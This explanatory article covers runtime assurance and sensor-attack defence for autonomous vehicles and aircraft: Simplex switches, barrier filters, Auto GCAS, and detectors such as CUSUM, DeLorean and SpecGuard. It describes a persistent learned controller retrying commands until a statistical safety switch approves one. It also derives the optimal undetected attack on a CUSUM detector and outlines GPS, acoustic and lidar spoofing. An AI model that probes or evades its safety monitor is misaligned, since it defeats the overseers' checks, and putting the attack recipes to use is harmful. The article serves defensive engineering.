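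This reply is sound for safety, provided that the limit still holds for the damaged machine. It doesn't ensure that the adapted controller will do its task well, since a robot that stops whenever it approaches the limit is safe but useless. More seriously, damage can shrink the recoverable region. A vehicle that has shut down half of its horizontal thrusters can't turn away from an obstacle as sharply as before, so a safe distance calculated for the intact vehicle may be too short. Engineers have to calculate the limit for the worst damage they intend to tolerate, or have the system tighten it when it detects a fault, in which case the guarantee depends on a correct diagnosis.

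Adapting to a fault can also remove the capacity a robot needs for its fallback. The underwater vehicle could in principle balance its two vertical thrusters as it does the others, by weakening the good one to match the bad one. Its designers ruled this out because the vehicle might then lack the thrust to surface. If a vertical thruster weakens, the software raises an alarm and leaves both thrusters as they are. If the warning persists, the vehicle surfaces while it still can.

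## A trusted controller that overrides a complex one (1990s onwards)

The Simplex architecture places a fixed, verified limit on a controller that may change. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade a plant's control software while the plant was running. A new version might perform better but contain undiscovered bugs, so engineers kept an older, simpler controller ready to take over.

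Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller normally runs the system, and nobody has to verify it. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe, though it may do the job badly or just stop. A switch checks each command from the advanced controller and gives control to the fallback if the command is too dangerous. If the two controllers conflict, the fallback always takes priority. Airbus's two programs for slats and flaps, by contrast, were equals, so a disagreement between them did not show which one was wrong.

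Physical systems have inertia, so the switch has to act while the system is still in the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this region as the largest set of states R that meets two conditions:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If the system is in R and the fallback chooses the next command, the system will still be in R one time step later.

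The set of states R satisfies R ∩ U = ∅, and if s ∈ R then F(s, b(s)) ∈ R. Here s is the current state, U is the set of unsafe states, b(s) is the fallback's command in state s, and F(s, a) is the state one time step after command a is applied in state s.

The system stays safe because it never leaves R. At each step the switch predicts the next state F(s, a) under the advanced controller's command a, and lets the command through if that state is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts while the system is still in R, and by the second condition it can keep the system there for as long as necessary.

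The region depends on both the machine and the fallback. A car whose fallback can only brake has a smaller region than one whose fallback can also steer around an obstacle.

### A braking car

Suppose that a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres during the delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so the switch must act by the time the obstacle is 21.75 metres away. For any speed v, the car is in the recoverable region if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

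d ≥ 0.2v + v²/12.

A switch that checks this ten times a second must also allow for the 1.5 metres the car travels between checks.

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The switch still acts at 21.75 metres. The car again travels 3 metres during the delay, leaving 18.75 metres for braking. Its speed at the obstacle is √(15² − 2 × 3 × 18.75) = √112.5, or about 10.6 metres per second. The brakes have removed only half of the car's kinetic energy, although the switch and the fallback did what their designers had verified. To stop the car in time on this road, the switch should have acted at 40.5 metres.

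If designers always used 40.5 metres, the car would be safe on both surfaces, but on a dry road it would brake almost 19 metres earlier than necessary.

### Calculating the region in advance or while running

The car's recoverable region can be written as a one-line formula, so engineers can calculate it before deployment and the switch only has to evaluate the formula. Few machines are this simple. If both the motion and the safety limits are linear, standard methods can produce a fallback controller and its recoverable region together. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for nonlinear systems.

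The alternative is to simulate the fallback while the system runs. The switch predicts where the requested command will take the system, then simulates the fallback from there and checks whether it breaks any limit. Nobody has to describe the whole region, because the switch tests only the states that the system is about to enter. But this takes more computing power on board. A simulation can also look only a limited time ahead, so it should end in a state where the system can remain safely.

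A car's safe state is usually a standstill, although stopping can be dangerous in some places. For a small spacecraft approaching another in orbit, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, use "parking orbits", elliptical paths around the target that the spacecraft can follow indefinitely without using fuel. They also limit the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 metres per second at contact, and the limit rises by about 0.4 metres per second for every 100 metres of distance from the target.

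### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student pilot over Arizona in 2016, is the best-known fielded example of predicting a recovery in flight. The US Air Force began using it on its F-16s in 2014. The human pilot fills the role of the advanced controller. The system compares a predicted flight path with a stored terrain map. According to Edwards AFB, where test crews flew the system, the autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

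The system acts at the last moment, so pilots can fly low on purpose without constant interference. They can also override it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the system was built because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Air Combat Command reports that the development tests, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the method used earlier for failure-free hours, this supports 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about one pull-up in 560, if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. Airliners need far higher reliability, but a system that acts only when the aircraft is about to crash can fail occasionally and still save most of the pilots it tries to save. The risk it adds comes mainly from pulling up when there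 is no danger.

The official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, according to the undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The manufacturer's count is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the higher figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These counts are good evidence that the system works, but they leave out the crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes of this type.

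The US Navy also plans to install the automatic ground collision avoidance system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work on the system. New flight software has been in testing since July, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

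Auto GCAS has a simpler task than most monitors because the ground doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 responds to a pull-up, and the same manoeuvre is right in almost every case. But AFRL says that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so if the aircraft's position were wrong, the system would compare its path with the wrong terrain.

### The nearest safe command

A switch either leaves the advanced controller alone or removes it completely, which can make for a rough ride. A smoother method changes the requested command only as much as safety requires. Engineers call the rule it follows a control barrier condition. At each moment the filter chooses the command u that

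minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the state of the system.
- u_des is the command that the advanced controller requests, and u is the command that the filter sends instead.
- h(x) measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge.
- f(x) is the rate at which the state would change with a command of zero, and g(x) is the effect of the command on that rate.
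- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h. It converts the movement of the state into a rate of change of the margin.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, which sets how fast the margin may shrink.

The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as the system nears the edge, and not at all at the edge.

For the car on a dry road, ignoring the brake delay, the margin is h = d − v²/12. The command u is the car's acceleration, so braking is negative. The distance shrinks at a rate v, and the condition becomes

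−v − (v/6)u + α(h) ≥ 0.

With α(h) = 0.5h, this rearranges to u ≤ 3h/v − 6. If the advanced controller wants to hold a steady 15 metres per second, the filter treats it as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 48.75 m | 30 m | 0 |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | −3 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

The filter begins to slow the car gently at just under 49 metres, while a switch would do nothing until 18.75 metres and then brake as hard as possible. Hobbs and colleagues call such filters minimally invasive, although they may intervene much sooner than a switch. With α(h) = 2h, the same filter would start braking at about 26 metres and brake more sharply.

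The method fails if no available command satisfies the condition. This can't happen to the car on a dry road, because inside the region the formula never requires braking harder than 6 m/s², but on a wet road it can require more braking than the tyres can deliver. Mehmood and colleagues add that a computer may fail to find a good solution in time when the system is nonlinear.

Designers can keep a complete fallback behind the filter for such cases. Dunlap and colleagues propose several stages, starting with a filter that makes frequent small corrections. If the filter proves insufficient, or an operator wants time to investigate something odd, a backup controller takes over until a specified condition is met. A last stage, such as pointing a spacecraft's solar panels at the sun, is meant only to prevent total loss.

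### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. That suits a factory with engineers on site, but a robot on a long mission might be left moving slowly under its fallback until the mission ends. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which uses a neural network as the advanced controller, returns control to the network automatically and retrains it so that it is less likely to repeat its mistake.

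Phan and colleagues tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover could stop in 0.2 metres. The designers added 0.2 metres of clearance and a centimetre for anything protruding between the sensors' lines of sight, so at top speed the fallback had to take over before the nearest obstacle was closer than 0.41 metres. The fallback stopped the rover, turned it to a safe heading and moved off. The network regained control once every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. With a single threshold for both changes, control might have switched rapidly back and forth.

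While the fallback controller drove the rover, the network kept generating commands that the rover did not carry out. The software simulated each command for one time step and scored the result, subtracting 20,000 points if the command would have triggered the switch and adding 10,000 if the rover would have reached the target. The switch triggered in 456 of 10,000 runs, and those runs provided about 71,000 rounds of retraining.

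The researchers then tested the retrained network without the switch, from 1,000 random starting points. It gave an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Retraining helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training because it concentrated on the situations in which the network had gone wrong. The rover still needs the switch, since 8 of the 1,000 runs were dangerous. The obstacles were also in the same places throughout, which makes the task easier than driving somewhere new.

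In a related experiment on controlling an inverted pendulum, a safety filter interfered with learning. When the filter replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's safe one and the network learned from the replacement, the resulting networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When the network instead received a large penalty for its own unrecoverable command, the resulting networks gave none. A network that is not trained on the consequences of its mistakes can come to depend completely on the filter.

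Simulating the rejected commands requires a model of the machine. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining on the fallback's real actions and their results, which is more efficient and needs no simulation.

Phan and colleagues also tested their approach on an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A pump can't take insulin back, so the fallback turns the pump off. A deliberately under-trained network gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The recoverable region accounts only for low blood sugar, so the guarantee doesn't cover high blood sugar, which is also dangerous and which turning off the pump can't correct.

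### A fallback that nobody has verified

All these designs need a fallback that engineers have verified beforehand, which is hard to build for something like a swarm of aircraft. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture drops this requirement and checks the fallback's plans one at a time, during operation. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The fallback extends it into a complete plan that ends somewhere permanently safe, such as a standstill.
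3. A checker simulates the plan. If every state along the way is safe, the checker stores the plan and the system carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

The system therefore always has a checked plan stored. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. This means designers have to verify the checker and its model rather than the fallback.

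The researchers demonstrated the idea with simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, and the researchers knew it could fail with more than two. With three aircraft and no checker, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the checker, which required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, forming a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, with a closest approach of 1,500.5 feet.

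The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, which may be too slow for all 15. A single processor simulating them in turn would run at less than four times real time, covering about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft in each two-second cycle. If the check needs to look further ahead, it will not finish in time. The aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans, but the advanced controllers would rarely fly them.

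### Replacing the advanced controller

People often say that Simplex suits learned components because safety depends only on the switch, so a new advanced controller needs no new safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true for a system that cannot observe its own state exactly.

They begin with a case in which it fails. Suppose that the switch uses a statistical test that wrongly approves 5% of dangerous commands. A classic advanced controller proposes one command at a time. A modern learned one may propose several, or try again after a rejection, until something gets through. If it tries k dangerous commands and the test's errors are independent, the probability that the switch approves one of them is

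1 − (1 − 0.05)^k,

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The controller doesn't have to be malicious, only persistent. If the test tends to make the same error on every command, the increase is smaller, but designers can't count on that.

The solution is to calculate a whole set of permitted commands, and to limit the probability that the set contains any dangerous one. The controller can then search the set as long as it likes. Wan and colleagues prove that over a complete run

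P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the state estimator's range. εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the switch permits a command that would be dangerous in some state within that range. It can be zero if the switch uses a fixed calculation like the braking formula. η is the probability that the design-time safety argument fails, for example because the fallback doesn't work as claimed.

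The bound contains no term for the advanced controller, so this part of the guarantee holds. The controller must be able to reach the motors and brakes only through the switch. The switch must also not relax its checks because the controller reports high confidence, since a bad controller could report high confidence every time.

But the switch contributes only the middle term, and in a good design that term is zero. The remaining risk comes from the state estimate, the model and the fallback. If 2% of a car's journeys include a road more slippery than the model allows, η is at least 2%, however good the switch is. Most of those journeys will still end safely, because the car will never need its emergency brakes.

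How often the system relies on its safeguards depends on the advanced controller. Wan and colleagues therefore require Γ and η to hold for every possible controller, including a hostile one. Evidence collected with one controller may not meet that standard. Auto GCAS's record comes from flights with human pilots, who rarely fly toward the ground. A learned controller that did so ten times a day would rely on the automatic pull-up far more often, perhaps from attitudes that no test crew had tried.

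State estimates cause a further difficulty. Suppose that the car is 42 metres from the obstacle and its controller wants to hold 15 metres per second for another 0.2 seconds. On a dry road this is fine. On a wet one the car would then be 39 metres away and need 40.5 to stop. For any such command, Wan and colleagues show that

P(wrongly approving it when wet) + P(wrongly refusing it when dry) + D ≥ 1.

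D is 0 if the sensor readings follow the same pattern on wet and dry roads, and 1 if they always distinguish the two. With D = 0, a switch that wrongly approves the command on only 1% of wet roads must refuse it on at least 99% of dry ones. If a road sensor raised D to 0.6, the switch would still have to refuse it on at least 39% of dry roads. Better switching logic cannot avoid this trade-off, but the designers can fit better sensors, keep the car off wet roads, or allow only commands that are safe on both surfaces.

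Estimators can also create false confidence when they report each quantity separately. If a system estimates 13 quantities, each with a 95% range and independent errors, all 13 ranges contain their true values only about half the time.

### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A car can avoid every collision and still skip a delivery, enter a closed area or run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extended the switch to catch such problems. Before the car obeys a high-level command, a monitor predicts several steps ahead and checks that the car will stay clear of other traffic and can still visit the required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within its remaining budget. If any check fails, the fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

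They tested the monitor in a highway simulator by giving the car faulty mission commands. Without runtime assurance, the car completed 44% of its missions. A Simplex switch that checked only for driving hazards also scored 44% and detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor raised the figure to 73%. Each result comes from 108 runs, but these used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they are weak evidence about other roads.

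The success rate rose from 52% when the monitor predicted one step ahead to 72% when it predicted four, with almost no gain beyond that. The one-step monitor did worse despite triggering the fallback about three times as often, because it often detected problems too late to save the mission.

The fallback activated in all 30 unsuccessful runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed. Twenty-four of these runs included a failure of ordinary driving safety, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. This is a reasonable response to a hazard ahead, but it can't return the car to a missed checkpoint, and it may not keep the car safe in heavy traffic. These runs had no reachable safe state in the sense that the Simplex proof requires, or at least none that this fallback could reach.

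### Learned pilots and aviation standards

Flight tests have begun to put learned controllers in charge of real fighters. In a 2026 test over Edwards Air Force Base, a learned pilot flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile. Two human pilots sat in the cockpit with their hands off the stick, according to MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells jet flights. The manoeuvre provides evidence about the learned pilot's skill but little about how well a monitor would protect the aircraft, because that protection is tested only when the learned pilot makes a mistake.

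In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this kind of design in drones, and in 2021 it extended the standard to other aircraft. F3269 describes an architecture much like Simplex, in which a monitor and one or more recovery functions surround a complex function that developers can't fully assure. Developers must define the safe boundaries, show that the monitor covers them, and provide evidence about the whole protective system, including its inputs. A safety assessment determines how rigorously they must build the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions.

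In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate, and to monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions and its outputs within set limits. Applicants must also judge whether their evidence about the component is sufficient or whether the system needs an extra layer of protection. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning its guidance into formal specifications.

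The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan for developing assurance methods and imposes no requirements. It treats systems that continue to learn in service as a separate problem from those that finish learning before deployment. EASA's concept paper does not cover learning in service. An aircraft maker could therefore use the guidance to argue for a fixed neural network inside a Simplex switch, but would find much less support in it for a network that retrained itself during operation, as the rover's did.

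## Detecting false sensor data and recovering from it (2010s onwards)

As the White Sands trial showed, an attacker can mislead a vehicle through its sensors without changing its code. Encryption inside the vehicle does little to prevent this, because the false signal enters through the sensor. Since the 2010s, researchers have looked for ways to detect false readings by observing the vehicle's behaviour, and to keep control without relying on those readings.

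### How attackers falsify readings

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint satellite signals. A nearby transmitter can imitate those signals and slowly overpower them, so that the receiver switches to the fake signals without a visible jump. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) cites reports of spoofing that affected the navigation of more than 24 ships in the Black Sea.

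The gyroscopes and accelerometers in drones contain tiny moving parts. Sound at the resonant frequency of these parts shakes them, and the sensor reports motion that isn't happening. The flight controller then tries to correct the false rotation, which makes the drone rotate. *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee et al., 2018) shows a quadcopter leaving its planned route and crashing when attacked with such sound.

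Strong light can distort a camera's image. Some drones hold their position by tracking the ground with a downward-facing camera, and light projected onto that ground can make them drift. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, so an attacker who sends back pulses at chosen moments can add false points to the scan or mask real ones.

If a neural network interprets the readings, the attacker can also exploit what it has learned. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate which small changes to an image most reduce its confidence that a stop sign is present, and print them as a sticker. To make the sticker work on a real road, the attacker optimises it over many simulated distances and angles. With lidar, a few well-placed false points can make a network detect a vehicle that isn't there. Researchers have also 3D-printed objects whose shape makes both camera and lidar networks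 miss them. The sensors record these objects accurately, so checking the readings for tampering would find nothing.

Deceiving one component does not always cause an accident. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in *SoK* and followed the errors through the rest of the vehicle's software. An object that disappears from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. Tracking software ignores brief errors, and a false obstacle causes hard braking only if it appears close to the vehicle, where lidar spoofing is most difficult. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines several sensors. Many published success rates therefore describe a network or a sensor in isolation, and the danger to a complete vehicle is less certain.

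### Comparing readings with physics

A vehicle obeys the laws of motion whatever its sensors report. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system. If a drone is 100 metres along its route and moving at 10 metres per second, it should be at about 101 metres a tenth of a second later. If the GPS reports 103, either the reading or the prediction is wrong.

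The difference between the two is the residual,

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t),

where y(t) is the sensor's reading at time t and ŷ(t) is the value that the model predicts from earlier readings and the commands sent to the motors. At White Sands, a monitor of this kind could have compared the reported climb with what the rotors were doing.

Choi and colleagues built such a monitor without needing the source code of the vehicle's software. All quadcopters obey equations of the same form, so the researchers recorded test flights and fitted the coefficients to each vehicle. They inserted the check into the vehicle's main control loop. The check adds up the errors over a fixed period, raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold, and resets the total to zero for the next period. They applied it to 11 vehicles, including ground rovers. It added less than 2.3% to the running time, raised no false alarms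 in normal operation, and detected false sensor readings, false motor commands and corrupted control settings.

Resetting the total to zero after each period can let a weak attack go undetected. Suppose each period contains three readings and the threshold is 5. A steady error of 1.5 adds up to only 4.5 before the reset, so the alarm never sounds, however long the attack lasts. A longer period would catch this error but would need a higher threshold to tolerate ordinary disturbances, and the detector could respond more slowly.

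Quinonez and colleagues changed both parts of the method. They replaced the linear model, which treats effects as proportional to their causes, with the standard nonlinear equations of flight. A quadcopter moves sideways by tilting, and its sideways acceleration depends on the sine of the tilt angle. The linear model uses the angle itself in place of the sine, which is almost exact at 5 degrees but about 9% too high at 40. A more accurate model leaves smaller residuals in normal flight, so the alarm can be more sensitive.

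### The cumulative test

They also replaced the fixed period with a running total, known as the CUSUM test. After each reading,

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + |r(t)| − k),

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds h. The total starts at zero. The allowance k is the amount of error that the test forgives at each step, and h is the alarm threshold. Small residuals bring the total back towards zero, while larger ones build it up for as long as they last.

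Suppose the residual is a difference in speed, with k = 0.5 metres per second and h = 5, and the monitor checks it once a second. A steady discrepancy of 1.5 metres per second adds 1 to the total at each step. The total equals the threshold after five steps and exceeds it on the sixth, which triggers the alarm. A discrepancy of 0.4 metres per second is below the allowance, so the total stays at zero. If the vehicle uses this false speed to estimate its position, the estimate drifts by 24 metres in a minute without an alarm.

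Lowering k would reduce the drift but increase false alarms. If ordinary wind produces an average residual of 0.3 and designers set k to 0.25, the total rises by about 0.05 a second and triggers a false alarm in under two minutes. Because k has to be larger than the model's normal error, a more accurate model allows a lower k.

An attacker who knows the test can do better than a steady 0.4. Quinonez and colleagues show that the most damaging undetected attack chooses each residual to be

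|r(t)| = h + k − S(t − 1).

In the example, the first false reading is off by 5.5 metres per second, which takes the total exactly to the threshold. Each later reading is off by 0.5 metres per second, which keeps the total there. Over a minute this produces about 35 metres of drift, compared with 24 for the simpler attack. They propose judging a detector by whether the vehicle can survive this worst case.

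The drift an attack can cause without being detected is a better measure than speed of detection alone. In demonstrations, the test caught a GPS attack on a drone in 0.2 seconds and a false camera image on a small car in 0.1 seconds, but both attacks changed the readings abruptly. Designers can add the undetected drift from a slow attack to the vehicle's safety margin, but the drift keeps growing while the attack continues, so the vehicle eventually needs a second, trustworthy source of position.

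### When half the sensors are false

A residual shows that two sources disagree, but it may not show which one is wrong. A vehicle can still work out the true state if enough of its sensors give correct readings, but there is a limit, derived from control theory, on how many false sensors it can tolerate.

Suppose a vehicle has four position sensors and an attacker controls two of them. Two sensors report that the vehicle is at 0 metres and the other two report that it is at 100 metres, and each pair is consistent with the vehicle's motion. Either pair could be the false one. The readings would be the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can determine where the vehicle is.

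The argument works for any number of sensors. If the attacker may control q of p sensors and q is at least p/2, the sensors can be split into two groups of at most q each. One group can then report a false state that is as believable as the true one. In general, the true state cannot be recovered once half or more of the sensors are false.

The result depends on three conditions: the attacker can choose any false values, the vehicle does not know in advance which sensors to trust, and it has no other reliable evidence about its state, such as a known starting point.

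To recover a system's state, fewer than half its sensors can be under attack, but meeting that limit is not always enough. If up to q sensors may be under attack in a linear system without noise, the state must still be recoverable from the readings after removing any 2q sensors. A system with three position sensors can tolerate one false one, because the sensor left after removing any two still gives the position. If someone spoofs the GPS receiver on a drone that also has a compass, a barometer, a gyroscope and an accelerometer, only one of the five sensors is false. But none of the other four measures horizontal position directly, so a majority vote among the five would be meaningless.

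Counting sensors can also make an attack seem harder than it is. A signal that deceives one GPS receiver may deceive an identical one beside it. In another review with the short title *SoK* (for "systematization of knowledge"), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that electrical interference conducted along shared wiring can reach every redundant sensor. An attacker who uses this interference deliberately causes a common-cause failure.

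A vehicle can get around the limit if it had reliable readings until a few seconds ago, because it can estimate its present state from those readings and the commands it has given since. Recovery methods depend on this estimate, which becomes less accurate with time.

### Shallow and deep recovery

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop or land, but that may be dangerous over water or traffic, and it could deliver the drone to the attacker. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the drone flying.

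Shallow recovery replaces the suspect readings with estimates and keeps using the original controller. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, used "software sensors", which predict what the real sensors should read. Akowuah, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery-by-Learning*, trained a neural network to make the estimates from past readings and the relationships between sensors. Their method needs no equations of motion, but they tested it only on recorded data and in a simulator.

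Deep recovery switches to a controller designed for the emergency. This controller can aim for a safe target and allow for poor estimates, whereas the original is designed for fresh readings and may react badly to stale ones. However, engineers already know how the original behaves, and they have to test the second controller as well.

Many deep methods ignore every sensor after an alarm, in case all of them are compromised. This is safe if they are, but it discards good data when only one sensor is under attack. For example, a drone with a false GPS position still has a working barometer, but a controller that ignores it can no longer measure how fast the drone is climbing.

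### DeLorean

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes DeLorean, a system that tries to remove only the sensors giving false data. It relies on an existing detector to raise the alarm and has three parts.

1. **Saving trusted states.** During normal operation, DeLorean records the vehicle's estimated position, speed, orientation and other quantities in successive periods of 15 to 18.5 seconds. When an alarm sounds, it discards the current period, which may contain false data, and keeps the one before.
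2. **Finding the false sensors.** It checks how much each quantity has changed between readings, and treats a sensor as false if the changes are repeatedly too large.
3. **Reconstructing the state.** It keeps using the honest sensors. For the others, it starts from the last trusted state and calculates forward, using the equations of motion and the commands sent to the motors.

A dedicated recovery controller then steers using the combined state.

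The length of DeLorean's recording period is based on an experiment in which a slow attack on GPS could go undetected for about 15 to 18 seconds, longer than an attack on any other sensor. A shorter period might end before the alarm, and DeLorean would then save false data as trusted.

For the diagnosis, the researchers flew 15 to 25 missions without attacks on each vehicle and measured the normal changes e in each quantity. The limit for that quantity is

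δ = median(e) + 3 × standard deviation(e).

DeLorean checks two successive changes, which span four readings, and flags the sensor only if both exceed δ. A single gust or sharp turn is less likely to push both above δ than just one. The calculation uses a factor graph, which breaks a large probability problem into small functions that a drone's computer can evaluate quickly.

In simulations with one to four types of sensor under attack, DeLorean correctly identified the false sensors in 95% of cases. Three simpler methods, which compared each residual with a threshold, did so in 56% to 62.5%. When the researchers used wind to provoke false alarms, DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery in one of 20 missions (5%), compared with three or four of 20 (15% to 20%) for the simpler methods.

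One test on a real drone shows why diagnosis helps. The researchers falsified its GPS and accelerometer readings while it was climbing to 10 metres. A recovery controller that ignored all the sensors underestimated the drone's altitude and drove it up to 18 metres. After a second attack during landing, the drone came down 15 metres from its destination. In a similar mission with DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during the first attack and landed at its destination.

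The researchers then compared four methods on a simulated drone and a simulated rover. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination and did not crash or stall. The table gives the percentage of successful missions.

| Sensor types attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Recovery ignoring all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
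| 2 | 20 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 82 |
| Average | 17 | 24 | 84 | 94 |

DeLorean averaged 94%, compared with 17% for software sensors and 24% for PID-Piper, an earlier method from the same research group that uses a learned controller. The strongest competing method reached 84%, so diagnosis adds about 10 percentage points. That gain disappears when all five sensor types give false data, because DeLorean then has no reliable sensor to keep and does the same thing as the competing method.

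The average also gives equal weight to attacks on one type of sensor and on all five. PID-Piper did as well as DeLorean when only one type was attacked. The low score for software sensors, 17%, conflicts with Choi and colleagues' report of safe recovery from attacks on multiple sensors. However, the developers of a rival method got that score by reproducing the software-sensor method and testing it against different attacks, so it doesn't settle how well the original could perform.

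DeLorean's success in 82% of missions with every sensor type under attack is consistent with the half-of-sensors limit, because DeLorean starts from a state it recorded before the alarm and navigates by calculation from there. Its errors accumulate, so the method can guide a vehicle through a short attack but can't replace its sensors indefinitely. If wind or a modelling error adds an unexpected acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, the position error is ½ × 0.1 × 15², or about 11 metres, after 15 seconds and 45 metres after 30 seconds.

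A patient attacker can also corrupt the saved states. The researchers tested this on a simulated drone with a gradually increasing error, which went undetected during the first recording period and moved the drone 3.28 metres off its path. An intermittent error moved it 2.1 metres. DeLorean saved false data both times but still recovered, because the errors were small. A less sensitive detector would miss larger errors.

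### SpecGuard

A drone that finishes within 10 metres of its destination may still have broken its mission rules on the way. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) shows this with a simulated drone flying a circle at a height of 30 metres. The rules required it to stay out of a forbidden area, remain within a 10-metre boundary and keep above 25 metres. After a GPS attack, an earlier recovery method prevented a crash, but the drone broke the first two rules. After a gyroscope attack, the same method let the drone drop to 15 metres and keep flying at that height, where it might have hit a building.

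SpecGuard is a neural network trained to recover without breaking such rules. Its developers write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. "The height must always stay above 25 metres" is one such statement. The logic can measure how well the vehicle is complying, as well as whether it complies. For the height rule, a natural measure is

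margin = height − 25 metres.

The margin is 5 at the planned height, 1 at 26 metres and −10 at 15 metres. During training, the network tries commands in a simulator and receives a reward based on this kind of margin for every rule, so it can learn to correct a descent before the drone breaks the rule. A version trained with only pass-or-fail rewards broke rules in more than 25% of cases even without an attack, while the version trained on margins broke none.

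The network must also work when sensor readings are false. Training it on every possible attack would take too much computing, so SpecGuard first reconstructs the vehicle's state from earlier data, as DeLorean does. This removes much of the false signal, so the network only has to learn to handle the smaller errors that remain.

The researchers tried the network both as the vehicle's permanent controller and as a second controller that takes over after an alarm. The second arrangement learned four times as fast and returned the vehicle to a safe state three times as fast, but it depends on the detector. SpecGuard is a neural network that has been tested but not proven, unlike the fallback in Simplex.

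SpecGuard recovered the vehicle from 92.1% of attacks, with no crashes or stalls, and prevented rule violations in 87.5%. The researchers report that it had one fifth the violation rate of five earlier methods, including DeLorean, and twice their rate of successful recovery.

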